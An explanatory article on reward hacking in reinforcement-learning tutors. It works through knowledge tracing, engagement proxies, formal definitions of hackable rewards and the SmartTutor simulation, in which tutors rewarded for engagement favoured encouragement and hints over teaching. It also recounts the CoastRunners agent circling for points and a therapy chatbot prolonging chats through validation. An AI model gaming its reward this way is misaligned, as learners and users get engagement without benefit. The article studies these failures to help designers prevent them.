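# Reward hacking in AI tutors: how rewarding engagement can favour easy work, and what can prevent it

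## What does a reinforcement-learning tutor do, and what is it rewarded for?

An intelligent tutoring system is software that estimates what a student knows and picks tasks, hints or explanations accordingly. In most commercial systems, people write the rules for these choices. Researchers have also built tutors that learn their own rules by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. It therefore gets better at whatever the reward measures. If the reward measures how busy or cheerful students are, the tutor can become good at keeping them busy and cheerful while they learn little, which researchers call reward hacking.

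### One decision and what follows from it

A student in a first programming course has written a loop that never ends, has tried twice to fix it, and has stopped typing. The tutor can praise the effort, give a hint about the loop's condition, explain how loops stop, or set a smaller exercise on the same idea. The *state* is everything the software has recorded so far (two failed attempts, forty idle seconds, an estimate of how well the student understands loops). The four options are *actions*, the number the tutor receives afterwards is the *reward*, and the rule for choosing an action in each state is the *policy*.

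*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and gives the usual objective as maximizing expected total reward over a sequence of interactions. No one tells the tutor the correct action for the stuck student, so it must learn from rewards alone, and these may come late. If the student passes a test at the end of the hour, the tutor cannot tell from that result which earlier hints and exercises helped, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

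Designers usually give more weight to near rewards than to distant ones. They multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is twenty steps away counts as 0.12 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and as 0.82 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Some tutors are *contextual bandits*, which predict only the immediate reward of each action in the current state and, apart from occasional experiments, take the action with the highest prediction. A tutor that uses a full *Markov decision process* also takes account of the state that the action leads to. Suppose a hint earns 0.5 now and 0.2 at the next step, while an exercise earns 0.3 now and 0.6 at the next step. The bandit gives the hint because its immediate reward is higher. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the second tutor sets the exercise, because it is worth $0.3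 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.84$ and the hint is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

Planning further ahead does not fix a badly chosen reward, though. If the reward is engagement, the tutor plans for engagement over a longer period. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes tutoring as a full decision process, but the agent in its simulated Python tutor, SmartTutor, is a contextual bandit. The tutor in *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) does plan ahead, maximising discounted engagement over the whole sequence within limits on what it may do.

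### Estimating what the student knows

A tutor cannot directly observe whether a student understands loops, so it has to infer this from the student's answers. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. The method treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks, and estimates the probability that the student has it. According to *Learning meets Assessment* (2018), the software tracks each skill separately and moves the student on once this estimate indicates mastery.

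The model uses four probabilities. The first is the chance that the student had the skill at the start. The *slip* probability is the chance of a wrong answer from someone who has the skill, and the *guess* probability is the chance of a right answer from someone who lacks it. The *learning rate* is the chance of acquiring the skill at each practice opportunity. The standard model leaves out forgetting, but *StanBKT* (2026) includes a probability for it.

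*Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets out the update in two steps. Say the estimate for loops stands at 0.30, with slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and learning rate 0.10, and the student answers correctly. The first step asks how likely it is that a correct answer came from someone with the skill:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

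The second step accounts for learning during the attempt, which raises the estimate to $0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.10 \approx 0.69$. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.15.

A single correct answer can more than double the estimate of a student's knowledge, and how fast the estimate rises depends on numbers that someone chose or fitted. *BEAGLE* (2026), which builds artificial students, starts them at an estimate of 0.10, with a slip rate of 0.05, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.25, and treats 0.70 as mastery. With those values, two correct answers in a row raise a beginner's estimate to 0.87.

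The arithmetic also holds only if the answer is the student's own. If a hint has just shown the solution, students with and without the skill are about equally likely to type it in, so the answer is no evidence either way. The estimate should stay at 0.30, or rise to 0.37 if the learning step still applies. Software that treats the copied answer like any other will record 0.69. A reward based on estimated mastery is closer to learning than one based on minutes or clicks, but it is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the designer wants.

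### Why engagement stands in for learning

Engagement means the observable signs that a student is taking part. Within seconds of the hint about the loop, the log records whether the student typed again, whether the answer was right and whether the session continued. Measuring learning requires the student to write another loop without help, preferably some days later, because a test straight after the hint would partly measure the hint. Tests also take up lesson time, so a designer may have only one score for judging a hundred decisions. Olukola and Rahimi say that deployable tutoring platforms typically optimise task completion, correctness or session length because genuine learning is hard to measure in real time.

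Each common signal leaves something out.

| Signal | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Time on task, session length | What the student does with the time; a student who understands quickly may finish sooner |
| Attempts and replies | Whether the student is reasoning or guessing |
| Correct answers | How easy the task was, and how much help came first |
| Completed tasks | Whether the student could do the same task alone |
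| Return visits | Whether the student came back to learn, out of habit or because a course required it |
| Good mood | The confusion that often goes with productive learning |

Olukola and Rahimi base the last row, perhaps the least obvious, on Sidney D'Mello and Art Graesser's research on students' emotions. Rewarding a tutor for a student's good mood gives it an incentive to end confusion quickly, even when the student would have worked through it and benefited.

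Several recent tutors reward something other than engagement. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026), the reward is the immediate learning gain from each recommended item, which a system can only estimate. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a tutor that controls when students get access to generative AI. The tutor's reward combines a large reward for a completed task with terms from learning theory and a small deduction for every time step, whereas a platform that rewards session length would add to the reward for that same time.

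*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a reward that a designer can calculate directly from old records. A failed item earns nothing, and a solved item earns more the harder it was. The paper combines this reward with the Rasch model, a standard formula that bases the chance of success on the gap between the student's proficiency and the item's difficulty. If the easiest item has difficulty 0 and the student's proficiency is 2, the expected reward is 0.73 for an item of difficulty 1, 1.00 for difficulty 2 and 0.81 for difficulty 3. The tutor therefore earns the most by choosing items near the edge of what the student can manage. If it earned one point per correct answer instead, the easiest item would have the highest expected reward, at 0.88. Even the difficulty-based reward is for a suitable level of challenge, which the paper distinguishes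 from a direct measure of learning gains.

### How much thinking an action asks for

The word "engagement" hides a further problem, since it covers several different things. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, separate behavioural engagement, such as attending class and doing homework, and emotional engagement, meaning positive and negative reactions, from the cognitive engagement that interests them. Most of the signals in the table belong to the first two kinds. For the third, Chi and Wylie sort what students visibly do into four modes, whose initials give the framework its name:

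- *Passive*: the student receives information and does nothing else with it, as in reading a text silently.
- *Active*: the student handles the material without adding to it, for instance by underlining or copying out a step.
- *Constructive*: the student produces something that goes beyond the material, such as an explanation in their own words.
- *Interactive*: the student and a partner build on each other's constructive contributions, with frequent turns. The partner may be a computer, provided that it responds to the content.

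They hypothesize that learning increases from passive to interactive because students handle new information differently in each mode. In the passive mode, they tend to store it in isolation. In the active mode, they connect it with what they already know, and in the constructive mode, they infer something new from it. In the interactive mode, each partner also draws inferences from the other's. Chi and Wylie illustrate isolated storage with a student who had read about blood clotting. When asked how a cut heals, she correctly described platelets forming a scab, but when asked for her own theory, she said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. To support their hypothesis, they cite laboratory and classroom studies of real students, particularly on note taking, concept mapping and self-explanation.

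Choosing an answer from a menu counts only as active, even if the tutoring program looks "interactive". The mode of engagement depends on what the student does, so a task cannot guarantee it. For example, a student who has to write a summary can delete the unimportant sentences and copy the rest, which turns a constructive task into an active one. Chi and Wylie acknowledge that visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to thinking, because a student who sits and listens may be thinking hard.

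Olukola and Rahimi use ICAP and two other educational scales to give each tutor action a *cognitive demand*, a score for how much thinking it requires from the student. Encouragement scores 0, a simple explanation 0.2, a hint 0.3 and a detailed explanation 0.4. Worked examples and knowledge checks both score 0.5, an exercise 0.8 and a new challenge 1.0. Low-demand actions are those with low scores, such as encouragement, simple explanations and hints.

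The ordering is a sensible rough guide, but it labels the tutor's actions instead of the student's, so the labels fit less well. Chi and Wylie point out that a tutor's hint can prompt constructive work, as when a tutor remarks that an account of blood flow seems to leave out the lungs. The scale treats a worked example as constructive, but a student who only reads it is using it passively. An exercise may require only putting numbers into a formula. Olukola and Rahimi also present the scores as a ranking and do not assume equal distances between them, so averaging several scores calls for some caution.

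### Reward hacking, and students who game the system

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that doesn't achieve the goal the reward was meant to serve. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it outscored human players by about 20 per cent.

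In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart argued in the context of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Time on task may well accompany learning in ordinary lessons, because more time gives a student more chances to learn. But a tutor that chooses its actions to increase time on task can lengthen the session without adding any of those chances.

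Olukola and Rahimi classify a tutor's policy as reward hacking if it earns a large share of the best achievable reward and also breaks a set of teaching constraints by more than a chosen amount. The constraints concern prerequisites, progress in estimated mastery, cognitive demand and the balance between engagement and mastery. A policy that earns a high reward within the constraints is a good policy, so not every popular tutor is reward hacking under this definition. However, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on where somebody sets the limits.

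Students can exploit a tutor too, and research on this is much older. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) uses "gaming the system" to mean getting correct answers and moving ahead by exploiting patterns in the software's feedback and help. Some students keep asking for help until the tutor displays the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until one is accepted.

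The researchers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, for 20 seconds at a time during a short unit on scatterplots. Gaming took up only 3 per cent of the time, and observers saw 24 per cent of the students do it at least once. But it was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with the final test score, at −0.38. Off-task chatting was far more common, but its correlation with the score was −0.19 and not significant.

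Weaker students gamed more, which could partly explain this, so Baker and colleagues compared the eight most frequent gamers with 24 students who had started about equally low and never gamed. The gamers averaged 44 per cent on the final test and the others 68 per cent. With so few gamers, the difference was only marginally significant, and an observational study cannot show that gaming caused the lower scores.

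In *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, Baker regrets using "off-task" in the 2004 paper's title and reports that the group stopped treating gaming as off-task after that paper. A student who clicks through hints is looking at the screen, sending input and completing problems, and so looks hard-working on most engagement signals.

In student gaming, the student exploits the tutor's feedback to get through the work, whereas in reward hacking the tutor's policy exploits the reward its designers chose, even when the student is trying in earnest. Both can happen at once. If a tutor is rewarded for correct answers, it receives the same reward when a student clicks through the hints to the solution as when the student works the problem out, so the reward provides no incentive to make the hints harder to abuse.

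## Why can an engagement reward favour the least demanding action?

Students who learn more may also take part more later, so an engagement reward can favour teaching if the tutor plans ahead. It favours easy work when the extra engagement that easy work brings now is greater than this later gain. A model with two actions illustrates when each outcome occurs, though most of its simplifications matter in practice.

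### A model with two actions

Suppose a tutor can either encourage the student or set an exercise. Encouragement earns engagement $e_1$ at once, and the exercise earns a smaller amount, $e_2$. The exercise also raises the student's mastery by $g$, and each unit of mastery adds $b$ to engagement at every later step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the later gain from one exercise is

$$bg(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma b g}{1-\gamma}$$

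Encouragement therefore earns more in total whenever

$$e_1 - e_2 > \frac{\gamma b g}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e_1 = 0.8$, $e_2 = 0.3$, $g = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, encouragement starts with an advantage of 0.5, which later gains from the exercise must offset. The values of $e_1$ and $g$ resemble those in SmartTutor, a simulated tutor built by Olukola and Rahimi, where encouragement adds 0.8 to engagement and nothing to mastery, and mastery grows by roughly 0.01 per step. The values of $e_2$ and $b$ are invented.

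| Discount factor | Later gain from the exercise | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step bandit) | 0 | Encouragement |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | Encouragement |
| 0.98 | 0.49 | Encouragement, just |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Exercise |

A one-step bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, always picks encouragement. A tutor that plans ahead changes its choice when the discount factor rises from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the student is the same.

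Without discounting, an exercise gains 0.01 in later reward for every step left in the session, so it makes up for the immediate reward it gives up only if more than 50 steps remain. In a session of 150 steps, the length that Olukola and Rahimi simulated, a perfect planner would set exercises for the first 99 steps, break even on the hundredth and offer only encouragement for the last 50. Learning near the end of the session comes too late to make up for the lost reward, unless the reward also counts later sessions.

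Much also depends on $b$, the link from mastery to later engagement. If $b$ were 0.1, the exercise would need more than 500 remaining steps. If $b$ were zero, no horizon would be long enough. $b$ could even be negative, since students who understand quickly may finish sooner. A tutor that looked further ahead would then have more reason to avoid teaching. Olukola and Rahimi's *MC-CPO* leaves mastery out of the reward, so mastery affects the tutor's choices only through later engagement and the limits the paper imposes.

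Planning matters in a similar way outside education. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) simulated 730 days of treatment for patients who may lose interest. One-step methods did well at low discount factors, but a planning method outperformed them as the discount factor rose. The paper calls the discount factor a clinical choice, and in a tutor it is likewise a teaching choice, even if an engineer sets it by habit.

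### Students who leave

The model assumes that the student stays to the end. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies systems whose dissatisfied users may leave for good, so the system's choices affect how long the interaction lasts. If hard work drives students away, rewarding a tutor for engagement favours easy work even more.

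But a student who leaves also stops learning, so encouragement can be the right choice even for a tutor rewarded only for learning. Suppose a student has just failed twice. Another exercise would raise mastery by 0.01 but carries a 5 per cent risk that the student quits. Encouragement teaches nothing and carries a 1 per cent risk. If a student who stays can expect to gain 0.50 in mastery over the rest of the course, the expected gain is $0.99 \times 0.50 = 0.495$ with encouragement and $0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.50 = 0.485$ with the exercise. Encouragement is better here because the tutor will teach later, whereas a tutor that only encouraged would produce no later learning. Olukola and Rahimi accept this point. They describe their zero-gain encouragement as a worst case and object to its overuse more than to any single instance.

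*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* builds this calculation into its tutor by replacing the fixed discount factor with the estimated probability that the learner continues. The value of an action is then its immediate learning gain plus that probability times the value of what follows, so keeping a student adds value only if the student goes on to learn something.

The researchers tested the tutor on 1,000 simulated learners studying 1,000 English words over 28 days, using a simulator fitted to logs from a vocabulary app. A policy that always chose the word the learner was least likely to recall lost nearly all learners by about day 20. The full tutor kept 31.1 per cent of learners to the end, with a final test score of 55.9 per cent. The best earlier method kept 11.2 per cent, with a score of 22.4 per cent. The researchers also removed three parts of the tutor in turn, and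 results worsened most when they set the probability of staying to a constant 0.99. The app had given the logged learners words at random, which helps to separate the effect of hard words from differences between learners, but the tutor itself never taught real students.

Rewarding only learning can also produce tutors that encourage students too little. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained language-model tutors on learning gains and reports that this reward gives them no incentive to encourage students or build rapport. The student in training was another language model, without a human learner's emotions, so a tutor risked little reward by being discouraging.

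### Weak evidence and early lock-in

In the two-action model, all the values are given in advance. A real tutor has to estimate them, and engagement is far easier to estimate than learning. Suppose each observation varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly that of a single answer marked right or wrong. To detect the 0.5 gap in engagement at twice its standard error, the tutor must try each action about 8 times. To detect a learning gain of 0.01 with the same confidence, it must try each about 20,000 times. Delayed tests make learning even harder to estimate, because it is difficult to tell which earlier actions contributed to the result (the credit-assignment problem).

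A learner that explores too little can get stuck on the worse action after a misleading start. A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the best average reward so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a standard example with two actions, each tried once, and rewards of 0 or 1. If the better action happens to return 0 and the worse one returns 1, the greedy learner never tries the better action again, because the worse one's average stays above zero. If exercises held students' attention 60 per cent of the time and hints 50 per cent, a greedy tutor would get stuck on hints in $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 20 per cent, of cases. The paper cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even after many initial samples.

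*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) traces the problem to a "decoy", a false model of the rewards that makes a poor action look best. The decoy correctly predicts the reward from that action, so repeating the action never exposes the mistake. Known relationships between the rewards of different actions can rule out decoys, and then greedy learning succeeds.

Neither paper is about tutors, and bad luck could also lock a tutor into assigning hard work. A tutor is more likely to abandon exercises, though, because students often fail at first and benefit only later. Lock-in is a less likely explanation for SmartTutor's behaviour, because its selection rule favours actions it has seldom tried.

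### Easy questions inflate the mastery estimate

A tutor can only estimate a student's mastery, which complicates rewarding mastery instead of engagement. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a practice system meant to promote both knowledge and engagement. The researchers could observe neither directly, so they built the reward from measures in the students' logs.

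Bayesian knowledge tracing is open to a particular error here. In the standard form that *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) sets out, each skill has a single guess probability, whereas real questions on the same skill differ in how easy they are to guess. Return to the student whose estimate for loops is 0.30, with slip and learning rates of 0.10. The software assumes a guess rate of 0.20, but the tutor asks true-or-false questions, for which the rate is 0.50. After one correct answer, the first step of the calculation should give

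$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.27}{0.62} \approx 0.44$$

The learning step raises this to 0.49, but the software records 0.69. The gap persists as correct answers accumulate:

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate recorded (guess rate 0.20) | Estimate justified (guess rate 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

An error of this size can push a student's estimated mastery past the threshold. In the earlier example from *BEAGLE*, a beginner passed the threshold of 0.70 after two correct answers. If the true guess rate were 0.50, the estimate should be only 0.65.

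The error also changes the tutor's reward. For the student in the table, one attempt raises the true probability of having the skill by 0.07, averaged over right and wrong answers. The recorded estimate also rises by an average of 0.07 on questions with the expected guess rate, but it rises by 0.18 on true-or-false questions. A tutor rewarded for the rise in estimated mastery would therefore receive more than twice as much reward for true-or-false questions, even though they teach no more.

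*StanBKT* offers some evidence that presentation can affect guessing separately from learning. One of its comparisons of different spacing and colour cues found a shift of 0.046 in the guess rate (95 per cent credible interval 0.002 to 0.091) and no credible change in the learning rate. That shift is much smaller than the 0.30 in the worked example. A designer can reduce the error by fitting a guess rate to each question, or by rewarding what students later do without help. *The Assistance Dilemma* likewise finds that a learning-gain reward favours teaching over telling only when the gain is measured in certain ways.

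### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can maximise a proxy without risk to the true goal. They compare how the two rewards rank policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

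$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Under an unhackable proxy, a worse policy may earn the same reward as a better one, but never a higher reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which would be better.

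The condition becomes much stricter once policies can involve chance. We can add a hint to the two-action model, giving the hint an immediate engagement of 0.70 and a mastery gain of 0.004, and keep the discount factor at 0.99.

| Policy | Engagement per step, with later effects | Mastery gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always encourage | 0.800 | 0 |
| Always give a hint | 1.096 | 0.004 |
| Always set an exercise | 1.290 | 0.010 |
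| Toss a coin between encouragement and an exercise | 1.045 | 0.005 |

The first three policies rank in the same order in both columns, but the coin toss ranks below hints on engagement and above them on mastery. A tutor that switched from the coin toss to constant hints would raise its reward and teach less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that do not increase in exactly the same direction always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem still applies when considering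 only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones.

For a finite list of policies, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of that proof by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. The original two-action tutor fails this condition because its fixed policies differ only in how often they set an exercise. Any reward that isn't constant therefore ranks them in one order or in exactly the reverse. The engagement reward switches from one order to the other as the discount factor passes about 0.98.

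These results show that hacking is possible, but Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the four-policy table, the policy that earns the most engagement also teaches the most. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what worries designers, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary lessons. Hacking then means that the policy with the highest proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. By this test, always setting exercises would not count as hacking. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy for engagement is constant encouragement, which would count as hacking if engagement and learning had been correlated in ordinary lessons.

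*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to errors in a model of the environment, which for a tutor would include a simulated student. Such a model can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality, and the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the problem cannot occur. A tutor trained on simulated students may need a long horizon for the students' learning to increase its reward, but a longer horizon also increases the risk that the simulator's errors will mislead it.

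### Longer sessions and what users want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how engagement and benefit can separate even when a platform sincerely wants to help its users. They model each user as two selves. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals, while a reflective self judges whether the time was well spent. Each item is worth $v$ to the reflective self until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. Time spent elsewhere is worth $W$ per item. The impulsive self carries on with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

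$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that benefits the user, and the second covers the part after the reflective self would have preferred to leave. With $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, a user with no impulsive self consumes 10 items and gets a benefit of 10. Raising $p$ to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 items and cuts the benefit to 6. When $p$ reaches about 0.91, the session lasts 20 items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, so a platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

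Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly items tempt the user to keep going) varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If the same changes also make items more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. When students stay longer with a tutor, session length alone cannot show whether its exercises have become more useful or merely harder to stop clicking through.

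The model measures welfare by users' considered preferences, which may differ from what they learn. It also assumes users can stay away, but students often can't if their course requires the software. Their teachers would then miss the warning a platform gets when users suddenly leave.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives more weight to what the user would otherwise be doing. Good content may improve an evening otherwise spent scrolling idly, but the same content harms a student who is putting off revision for an exam. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how users could steer an engagement-maximising algorithm. If a tempting item holds them for ten minutes and a useful one for five, they must refuse the tempting item more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by showing the useful one. Refusing is a sacrifice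 now and benefits users only later, so it is worthwhile only for those who look far enough ahead. A signal of disinterest that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, considerably reduces how far ahead they need to look.

Shirali cites a chatbot's educational mode as a case where long conversations benefit both student and platform, but the student benefits only if the extra time teaches them something. Shirali also describes a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with emotional validation, even when this delays the user's progress. This example is closer to a tutor that encourages too much.

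## What did simulated tutors do when rewarded for engagement, for mastery or for both?

The most direct test is the SmartTutor simulation, in which Olukola and Rahimi changed only the tutor's reward. The tutor rewarded for engagement mostly gave hints, encouragement and worked examples, while the one rewarded for mastery mostly explained. A third tutor, whose reward mixed the two and gave mastery the largest weight, encouraged students more often than either of the others. No real students took part, and several features of the simulation favoured these results from the start.

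### The SmartTutor experiment

SmartTutor covers 27 Python concepts, from variables to class inheritance, and includes a graph of their prerequisites. At each turn, the tutor picks one of the eight actions on the cognitive-demand scale. It is a contextual bandit whose neural network predicts the immediate reward from 124 numbers describing the current state, and it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

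Formulas simulate the students. Each action has a base gain in mastery and changes engagement by between −1.0 and +0.8, depending on the action and the student's state. Struggling students start with a mastery of 0.05 and learn at 0.8 times the base rate. Average students start at 0.15 and learn at the base rate, and advanced students start at 0.30 and learn at 1.2 times the base rate. High confusion can suppress learning, and struggling students reach that point soonest.

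Encouragement raises engagement more than any other action but adds nothing to mastery. The experiment therefore measures how often the tutor chooses it under each reward.

Olukola and Rahimi ran each reward with ten random seeds for each type of student. Every session lasted 150 interactions, which makes 30 sessions and 4,500 decisions per reward. The first reward was engagement alone and the second was mastery alone. The third was the mixture

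$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{eng}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{mas}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{ped}}$$

where $R_{\text{ped}}$ is +0.5 for an action that suits the student's situation and −1.0 for one that doesn't. (A fourth arm used the same mixture but restricted what the tutor could choose.)

### What each tutor chose

| Action (cognitive demand) | Engagement reward | Mastery reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement (0) | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% |
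| Simple explanation (0.2) | 16.6% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| Hint (0.3) | 26.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Detailed explanation (0.4) | 3.3% | 40.2% | 5.7% |
| Knowledge check (0.5) | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Worked example (0.5) | 20.6% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| Exercise (0.8) | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| New challenge (1.0) | 1.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Mean demand | 0.281 | 0.393 | 0.308 |

When the tutor was rewarded for engagement, 69 per cent of its actions had a demand of 0.3 or less, and under 5 per cent were exercises or challenges. When it was rewarded for mastery, it gave almost no encouragement and spent two-thirds of the session on explanations.

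Surprisingly, the tutor rewarded for both still chose encouragement for about one action in three, even though its designers gave mastery half the weight and engagement less than a third. Whether it did worse than the pure engagement tutor depends on the measure. Only 52 per cent of its actions had a demand of 0.3 or less, and its mean demand was slightly higher, because it had largely replaced hints and simple explanations with worked examples.

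The differences in learning were smaller than the differences in behaviour. Olukola and Rahimi report the average rise in mastery across all 27 concepts, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Simulated student | Engagement reward | Mastery reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 0.011 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.003 | 0.010 ± 0.006 |
| Average | 0.013 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.001 | 0.012 ± 0.007 |
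| Advanced | 0.013 ± 0.007 | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.016 ± 0.009 |

An average gain of 0.018 across 27 concepts equals about half of one concept over 150 interactions. No struggling student mastered any concept under any of the three rewards. The simulation left little room for larger gains, because the average would have risen by only 0.056 even if all 150 interactions had produced the typical gain of about 0.01 on one concept.

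The mastery reward still did better than the engagement reward for all three types of student. The advantage is uncertain for struggling students, where the gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, and fairly clear for average and advanced students, where it is about 2.6 and 3.5 times. Learning did not differ reliably between the mixture and the engagement reward.

### Why half the weight on mastery was not enough

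Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement gave the mixture tutor a dependable reward, while in many states the mastery gains from other actions were small or uncertain. Encouragement boosts engagement by 0.8, which adds 0.24 to the reward after multiplying by the weight of 0.3. The small gains probably matter more than the uncertainty, because the tutor gives a bonus to actions it knows little about. Comparing those gains with 0.24 understates how small they are relative to the reward for encouragement.

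The reason is that the tutor does not receive the raw quantities. Before applying the weights, SmartTutor multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. A full-strength encouragement is therefore worth

$$0.3 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

and a typical step in mastery is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.50$$

For a struggling student, who learns at 0.8 times the base rate, the second figure falls to 0.40. For an advanced student it rises to 0.60, still less than 0.72. A teaching action may also bring some engagement, which narrows the gap, but it starts at a disadvantage for every type of student.

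Even 0.50 is a generous estimate. The mastery-only tutor earned an average reward of 47.5 per session, or 0.32 per interaction, which corresponds to a rise in mastery of only 0.003. Half of 0.32 is 0.16, less than a quarter of what encouragement can earn. The best teaching action in a given state presumably earns more than this average, so its value is probably between 0.16 and 0.50 in most states.

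The third part of the mixed reward, a penalty for unsuitable actions, was too small to correct the problem. It subtracts 0.2, so an encouragement given at the wrong moment can still earn 0.52. Only the mixed reward penalised unsuitable actions, yet its tutor took the most, about 34 per session with struggling students, compared with 20 for the engagement tutor and 27 for the mastery tutor.

The reported totals also give an estimate of where the mixture tutor's reward came from. Of the 78 it earned per session, about 17 came from mastery gains and about 8 from its count of suitable and unsuitable actions, which leaves about 53 for engagement.

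| Part of the reward | Stated weight | Approximate share of reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30% | 68% |
| Mastery | 50% | 22% |
| Suitability of the action | 20% | 10% |

The stated weights don't describe the tutor's priorities, because good actions earned different amounts on different scales. For a typical step in mastery to be worth as much as an encouragement, mastery would need at least 2.4 times the weight of engagement. In SmartTutor it had 1.7 times. For the average step that the mastery tutor achieved, it would need about 7.6 times. If the suitability weight stayed at 0.2, the engagement weight would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.235 in the first case and to about 0.09 in the second.

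A designer can do this sum before training by writing out what each action earns in a few ordinary states. Rescaling the parts of the reward to a common range first would make the weights easier to interpret. Olukola and Rahimi rescale engagement and mastery this way when they check afterwards whether the two have diverged, but the reward used the fixed multipliers.

They also suggest that any engagement weight above zero might be enough for exploitation when such an action exists, but note that they tested only one set of weights. The arithmetic supports a narrower claim. In a state where a teaching action would raise mastery by 0.01, teaching earns the higher reward if the engagement weight is small enough. But if the student is too confused to learn from the next step, no action earns any mastery reward, and even the smallest engagement weight can make encouragement the highest-scoring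 action. That may be acceptable if the confusion then passes, since a confused student might need some encouragement.

### Why the mixture encouraged more than pure engagement did

The arithmetic explains why the mixture tutor often chose encouragement, but not why it did so more often than the tutor rewarded only for engagement. The engagement tutor has a stronger incentive to encourage, because a full-strength encouragement is worth 2.4 and a step in mastery is worth nothing.

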